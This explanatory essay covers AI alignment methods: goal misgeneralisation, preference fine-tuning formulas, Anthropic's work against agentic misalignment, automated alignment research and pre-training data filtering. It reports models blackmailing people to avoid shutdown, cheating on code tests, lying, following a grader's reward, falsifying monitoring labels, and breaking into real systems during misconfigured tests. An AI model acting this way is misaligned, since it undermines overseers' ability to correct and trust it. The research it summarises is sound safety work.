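# Aligning AI models by fine-tuning and data selection, and what understanding their internals would add

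## How models are trained, and what it means to say that they have goals

AI alignment is the effort to give AI systems the behavior and aims that people intend. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce these models by training them rather than by writing out rules. Each model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the output would have been better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights work, but training does not explain how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included more than 100 independent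 experts, lists the poor understanding of models' inner workings among the technical reasons why AI risks are hard to manage.

Developers therefore align models mostly from the outside, by choosing their training data, fine-tuning them, and testing their behaviour. Can anyone verify this way that a model's goals match human goals, without knowing what the model optimises for? Answering that requires knowing how models are built and what "goal" means when applied to a very long list of numbers.

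### How a model gets built

The first step is data curation, which means choosing, removing, rewriting or generating training text to shape what the model learns. Teams filter out duplicates and harmful material, and sometimes text containing dangerous knowledge. They repeat curation at every later stage of training because each stage needs its own dataset.

Pre-training is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes this as a next-word predictor that is fluent and has a lot of stored knowledge, but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduces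 an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Instead of answering, it continued with similar questions, including how to get away with murder. Pre-training had taught it only to continue text, and more questions are a plausible continuation of a list of questions.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards to change how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of program tests, another AI, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts the ratings people would give. Several formulas can turn scores into weight changes, but all of them need only the outputs and the scores.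 Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specification.

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its outputs. Researchers mostly study activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a given input. They can do this at any stage, with a base model, a partly trained copy or a finished product. Interpretability doesn't change the model by itself, but its findings can guide changes or help a developer choose between two models that behave alike.

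### The coin at the end of the level

A model's "goal" can mean three things. The intended goal is what the developers want. The rewarded goal is what the grader actually scores. The learned goal is what the trained model pursues across situations, and it may differ from both. Shah and colleagues use the nicknames "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour" for roughly the same three goals.

The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used RL to train an agent (a model that takes actions) on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot memorise them, but in every training level the coin was against the wall at the right-hand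 end.

Two candidate goals, "get the coin" and "run right", earn the same score on every training run, because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The training program uses only the score, so it can't favour one goal over the other. But if someone moves the coin to the middle of the level, an agent that heads for the end can jump over it and score nothing.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places and found that the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. Counting coins would have hidden this, because an agent heading right runs into many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) gives a standard agent's success rate with moved coins as 59.13%, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When Shah and colleagues repeated the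 experiment, they also made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In a situation that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples it trained on, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck against the first crate would also score zero, but that would be incompetence and would give us no reason to talk about the agent's goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this difference explicitly by scoring its agents on both the true goal and the stand-in goal, on levels where the two differ. The agents kept enough skill on those levels to pursue the stand-in.

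Competence can make the outcome worse when a model pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D game that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though its inputs included its mounting penalties.

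The reward cannot determine whether the agent learns "run right" or "get the coin", so the result depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, that is, their tendency to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-in goals when those goals use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback along the way. Beyond that, it is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained maze agents with the same RL algorithm, but found that they tended to favour shape over colour.

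Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze version, where the target was a piece of cheese, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Both fixes depend on someone having noticed which feature never varied. Shah and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty, because many things stay fixed throughout any training run and nobody can list them all in advance.

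### When the gaps are harder to tell apart

CoinRun is a clean example because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Only the goal the agent learned was different. In other cases the reward itself doesn't match what the designers want, which is known as goal misspecification. A model may then learn exactly what its training rewarded and still do something nobody wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in the same system.

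It can be hard to tell which gap explains a language model's behaviour. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered the grocery-store question with detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first thought this might be goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps the fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful". But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. The behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

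### Two senses of "optimises for"

Saying that the CoinRun agent "pursues" the right-hand end is a claim about its behaviour. In this first sense, a model optimises for a goal if its actions across many situations form a stable pattern that the goal predicts well. Shah and colleagues define goals this way and add that a model can have a goal in this sense without representing it internally or desiring it.

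Langosco and colleagues make the behavioural sense exact by comparing two hypotheses about a recorded run, *τ*. The first is that the run comes from an agent pursuing some reward function *R*. Under this hypothesis, the probability of the run is the sum, over all candidate *R*, of *p*(*τ* | *R*) times the prior weight of *R*. *p*(*τ* | *R*) is commonly set proportional to exp(*R*(*τ*)), so that runs that earn more reward are more likely. The second hypothesis is that the run comes from a "device", a fixed routine with no aim. Behaviour counts as goal-directed when the run is more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it reliably walked to the goal's former location. It gave 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when its starting point moved. The method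 needs a list of candidate goals, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Patterns of this kind can be surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young took 108 agents that had trained to reach one object at a time and offered them 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing *A* over *B* depends only on score(*A*) − score(*B*). Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, even though training had not required each agent's preferences to be consistent.

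The second sense depends on a system's internal structure rather than its behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap is their example of something that doesn't qualify. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it runs no search and contains no objective, because its designer did the optimising. They call the internal objective, where there is one, the mesa-objective, and distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a parallel split among philosophers between dispositionalists, who ascribe beliefs and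 intentions to an AI based on how it tends to act, and representationalists, who look for certain internal representations.

Explicit search is a demanding standard for having a goal, and some definitions are looser. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) counts anything learned that plays the role of a reward model, even implicitly, as an internally represented goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found something similar in 11 channels that tracked where the cheese was. They could redirect the agent by changing a single activation. The network had several context-dependent goals, spread redundantly over its parts, rather than one clearly stated objective. Researchers have begun to combine behavioural and internal evidence for language models too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation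 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a model's moves in a grid world with the best possible moves, and decodes a coarse map of the agent's and target's positions from the model's internals.

In the behavioural sense, the coin agent optimises for getting as far right as it can. In the representational sense, it may not optimise for anything, since a set of reflexes such as "go right" and "jump at crates" would play the game just as well. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate an inner optimiser. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, but when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it and kept going, all 114 times. The two parts had learned different proxies for the coin,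 so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either sense describes an objective fact. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its goal can always be specified more finely. Looking inside does not obviously help, since two systems can implement the same goal quite differently. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This does not seem a strong enough reason to stop asking about the coin agent's goal, because moving one object decides between two hypotheses about it. But their argument is a fair warning against expecting a single complete answer to "what is its goal?"

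### What there is to verify

The verification question has a weak form, whether the model will behave acceptably where people use it, and a strong form, whether its goals are the ones people want. The coin agent shows that the answers can differ. In a game whose coin never moves, the agent always behaves acceptably, even though its goal is not the one people want.

The weak form is more tractable, and researchers can pursue it without attributing goals to a system. Rajcic and Søgaard propose doing this by watching systems act in realistic simulations. The difficulty is predicting how a system will behave where people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

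*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, illustrates why the strong form still matters. The researchers asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. A model that follows its grader in this way can look identical to a well-aligned one as long as the grader's preferences match the developers'.

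The evidence needed to answer the strong question depends on what "optimises for" means. If it describes the model's behaviour, the strong question is the weak one extended to every situation the model might meet, and more varied testing is at least the right kind of evidence. If it refers to an objective represented inside the model, behaviour is only indirect evidence, because different objectives can produce the same actions.

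Some researchers and developers think that well-chosen data, fine-tuning and broad testing are the practical way to get models that behave acceptably, and that acceptable behaviour is what matters. Others think that testing cannot settle the strong question, so people have to understand models before trusting them. A more modest view is that knowledge of a model's internals is further evidence to use alongside training and tests. Shah and colleagues recommend both varied data and interpretability, but warn that selecting models with interpretability tools may produce a deceptive model that the tools also fail to detect.

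## The case for fine-tuning, and how it is done

The case for relying on fine-tuning and testing rests on the claim that a model trained on good examples, the reasons behind them and a wide variety of situations will generalise and behave well in situations it wasn't trained on. Developers can check this by testing the model in some of those situations. They need to know which training leads to which behaviour, but not how the network produces that behaviour.

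Jan Leike (2026), who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, makes this case in *Alignment is not solved*. Early in 2025 he was getting nervous because RL had become a much bigger part of training, and the first models to get a lot of it behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries, but he now says the memo hasn't held up well.

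Leike changed his mind because of automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to lure a model into misbehaving in an invented scenario and another AI judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. He considers the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. His main lesson is that simple interventions work very well. His team made some supervised examples, some RL prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model to counter blackmail and similar behaviour, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero.

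Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) gives two reasons why researchers have become more hopeful. Models absorb a wide range of human-like motivations from pre-training, so a word like "harmless" already means something to them when fine-tuning begins. Models have also improved gradually, which lets developers find mistakes and correct them in the next version. Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes Claude's character, says in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026) that developers should at least teach models to be good the way people teach each other, and that skipping this step "seems kind of crazy".

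None of them claims the work is finished. Boaz Barak of OpenAI argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that alignment has not improved enough to keep up with the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but his 2025 essay is called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. For the harder stage, he plans to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and trustworthy enough to do it. He expects the team to be able to judge the model's work because alignment research is their own field.

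### How preferences become weight changes

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a prompt *x* and an example response *y*, which is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum gets smaller as the example response becomes more likely. Pre-training uses the same calculation on a far larger and less selective body of text.

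Imitation requires somebody to write a good response. Often it is easier to judge which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of such judgements. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score *r*(*x*, *y*). They assume that a rater will prefer *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ with probability

σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

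Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Brown and Young's scores for their maze agents. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Developers choose the reward model's weights to minimise the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)) over the comparisons they have collected.

The model then produces its own responses, and RL adjusts it to maximise the average of

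*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π₀ is the model as it was before RL. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price, the model could drift towards strange responses that the reward model scores highly only because raters never compared anything like them.

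The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). One extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to other responses by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this solution to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the comparison formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

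loss = −log σ(β [log (π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))]).

Suppose a user asks how to read a colleague's private email. The preferred response declines and explains why, and the rejected one gives instructions. Suppose also that β = 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The model then gives the refusal about 7.4 times its original probability and the instructions about 0.37 times theirs. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69. Further training on this pair would widen the gap and lower the loss.

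Every term in these formulas is either the probability of a text or a score for one. Weight updates change the network's internals, but no term refers to its activations or to any objective it might represent. Two models that give the same probabilities to the same responses have the same loss, even if one has learned to respect privacy and the other to avoid whatever a grader would mark down. This is the CoinRun problem again, so the developers' choice of texts matters a great deal.

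### Where the training signal comes from

Large-scale human rating is slow and leaves the standard implicit in thousands of separate judgements. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, starts from a written list of principles. Anthropic describes it as a way to give models explicit values instead of values set implicitly by human feedback. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. For the RL stage, an AI uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the reward model to its choices instead of human ones. The principles therefore affect training only through the texts and preferences that people or models derive from them.

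OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, teaches the rules more directly. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers put the relevant part of a safety policy in the prompt and collect responses whose reasoning refers to it. A judge model with access to the policy selects the good responses. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being given them. Next, they train the model with RL, using the judge model to provide the reward. The method needs no human-written answers. Researchers have since stress-tested it for covert rule-breaking.

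The written standards differ. Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution, told W Magazine that the document sets out Claude's situation and what is important, to help Claude judge hard cases well. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) that OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), still reads it as a set of rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new text, and it is exploring training methods that might help them internalise it.

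One of Anthropic's attempts to close that gap, Model Spec Midtraining, teaches a model the content of its specification before the usual alignment training. A Chinese press article, 虎嗅网's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), reports that the method cut misalignment from 68% to 5% in one experiment and from 54% to 7% in another, and that later alignment training needed roughly 10 to 60 times less data.

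### Teaching reasons as well as refusals

A detailed public record supports Leike's claim about simple interventions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with "agentic misalignment", a failure it had found the year before in models from several developers. In one test, the model works as an email agent and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it tempts the model to do something wrong.

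Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and took no actions. They think that when the model met a dramatic scenario with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They rejected the alternative explanation that some other part of training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, because misalignment fell during RL, even in their baseline model.

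They first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on situations closely similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios that gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average misalignment rate on three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

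The next version used the same kind of scenario with better responses. To generate them, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, telling the model to be open about its uncertainty, work within accepted rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed the added instructions before training. The assistant refused in both datasets, but in the new one it spent more of its response explaining the ethical considerations. Training on the new dataset reduced the rate to about 3%, and expanding that dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so dataset size does not explain the difference.

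A different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked as well as the 85 million. In this "difficult advice" set, the person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one example, a security architect at a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human authorisation. Claude declines to pick a new threshold, suggests faster responses for actions that are easy to reverse, and asks whether the authorisation process could be quicker. The model is never tempted itself, and the conversations contain nothing like the blackmail test.

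To make this dataset, Claude wrote a scenario based on a section of the constitution, revised the prompt, drafted a response and then rewrote the response to fit the constitution more closely. Kutasov and colleagues left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without revising the prompts, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, about 19 times the rate with the full procedure and close to the model's starting rate. So the advice format did little to reduce misalignment without high-quality responses.

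These experiments support the claim that reasons matter, but they do not separate the effect of reasons from that of other improvements made when a model rewrites an answer. Broader audits give evidence about generalisation. Training on near-copies of the honeypots lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated audits. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test's own distribution is risky, since it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

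Their warning also applies to Leike's figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first model whose agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero, had trained on those near-copies. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Opus 4.5's score of zero on the agentic misalignment test is therefore much better evidence that it behaves well in general than Sonnet 4.5's score is.

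### Changing what the model expects of an AI

If Claude was drawing on old stories about AIs, training it on different ones might help. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated articles, stories or reports, written like pre-training text, to instil a belief or a character. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then gave it ordinary chat training. The fiction did not deal with blackmail or other honeypot situations, yet the model misbehaved significantly less often on the honeypots than one trained without the stories.

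They then generated a much larger collection of documents about the constitution, including imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on these documents and positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In an appendix, they report a fall from over 60% to 25% for a collection of more than 300 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories that narrated a character's reasoning and healthy ways of coping, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

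The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chats that conveyed the same information. The suggested explanation is that the model is already used to learning facts from documents because of pre-training, whereas a chat may also teach it that the assistant tends to make things up on this subject.

Models that recalled the constitution's text better also did better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test, which suggests that they were not just learning to recite it. But the models gave different answers when researchers asked "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The gap remained even in Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model does not yet fully identify with the Claude character. Some of what it learned may therefore be a description of somebody else, which leaves it unclear whether the model's own goals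 are the intended ones.

Later training can undo earlier training, so the team also tested whether the gains would last. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, one with only generic supervised training and three that had first trained on the constitution documents. The team then trained all four with RL in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The benefit of the documents survived RL and combined with it to produce a better final model. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle because the RL pushed in the same direction as the documents. RL on coding tasks with graders that a model can fool would be a harder test.

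To test the effect of variety, the last experiment added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to RL environments in which users make harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Honeypot scores still improved faster than with the plain chats, though the effect was small but significant.

### Letting models search for the fixes

All of this work consists of proposing a dataset, training, testing and trying again, so developers can hand much of it to AI agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A larger study followed in August.

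*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the result for the other agents to see. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data, and a monitor checked their code before each run.

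For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them got zero overall. The evaluators also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

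The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool that generates new conversations to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. Kutasov and colleagues had found the same with a single kind of honeypot, and both results suggest that variety helps generalisation.

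For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs. The human ideas averaged 20%, though the best one came much closer. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results.

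The comparison favored the agents because they could test and revise their methods and the humans could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using agents to find promising methods for people to refine.

The methods that improved safety may also have made models worse at following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed because the tests were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent re-ran the same method hoping for a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating.

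In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment data but little of Anthropic's full alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had a dataset of about 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This suggests that good behaviour can be produced with little data and time, though the evidence is weaker than the results on unseen benchmarks because the agent was optimising for that same audit.

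The agents also borrowed some tools from research on model internals. For sycophancy, they used activation steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it writes, to produce cleaner training examples. Leike's team also examined Opus 4.5's internals to estimate how much its recognition of tests had improved its audit scores, and judged the effect fairly minor. So even the strongest recent results for fine-tuning come from work that made some use of internals.

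### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusion to failures that somebody already knows how to measure. An agent has nothing to optimise for when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their gains survive extensive RL on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, explain why the rest of alignment research may be harder to automate. Much of it has no clear criterion of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. Even AI agents that are not trying to sabotage anything could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

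Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than chats, or why RL improved recall of the constitution without improving scores on open-ended alignment questions. They say these gaps limit their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings, which is a serious weakness in a case that rests on generalisation. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. They also state that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

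Their caution soon looked justified. In July 2026, Anthropic presented four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. In September, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during misconfigured security tests. The models included Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, both newer than Opus 4.5. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The investigators found that adding more alignment environments to RL reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a held-out test, but could not identify a single root cause.

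## What choosing the pre-training data can and cannot do

Fine-tuning starts from a base model that may already have learned facts that would help somebody build a biological weapon. Its training text also includes stories in which an AI turns against its makers. Developers can address both problems earlier by changing the pre-training corpus. They can remove text so that the model never learns certain facts, or change the mix of text about AI so that the model learns to predict that an AI will behave well. The evidence is considerably stronger that the first method works.

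### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Keeping dangerous material out of the pre-training data matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers can't monitor how these models are used or stop people from fine-tuning them, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would better withstand such fine-tuning if it had never seen the dangerous material.

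The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. This search takes little computing, and more than 90% of documents stay in the corpus without further checks because they contain fewer than two of the terms. A small classifier then examines the remaining documents and keeps the harmless ones, such as ordinary biology articles that mention pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

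The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered corpus. For the "strong" filter, they used the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9.36% in a final phase with higher-quality text. For the "weak" filter, they added the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed there to 4.96%. They replaced the removed documents so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

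O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not appear to drop.

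The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the threat-related documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as earlier defences had. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models none of the missing knowledge. This suggests that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, whereas the filtered models lacked it.

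O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much, because somebody who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good training material is the more likely obstacle, since the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder to get.

A filtered model can still use facts that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt and asked questions that it answered. A search tool could supply the same text. Circuit breaking prevented models from using supplied text this way, so it complements filtering, but every defence failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of false biology, with no clear benefit. Fine-tuning on these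 documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Finer cuts

Removing whole documents discards good text when only a sentence is dangerous, and it misses dangerous sentences in documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. They mention that GPT-2 learned some French from occasional quotations in its English training documents, an early sign that small fragments matter.

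Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from their models while keeping biology, a closely related subject, because the models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They filtered individual tokens, either by keeping the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or by replacing them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, both methods should preserve more biology knowledge than document filtering. A comparison of 521-million-parameter models at many filter settings confirmed that token filtering does.

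When medical tokens were replaced in the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, which is encouraging for developers who train much larger ones. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing.

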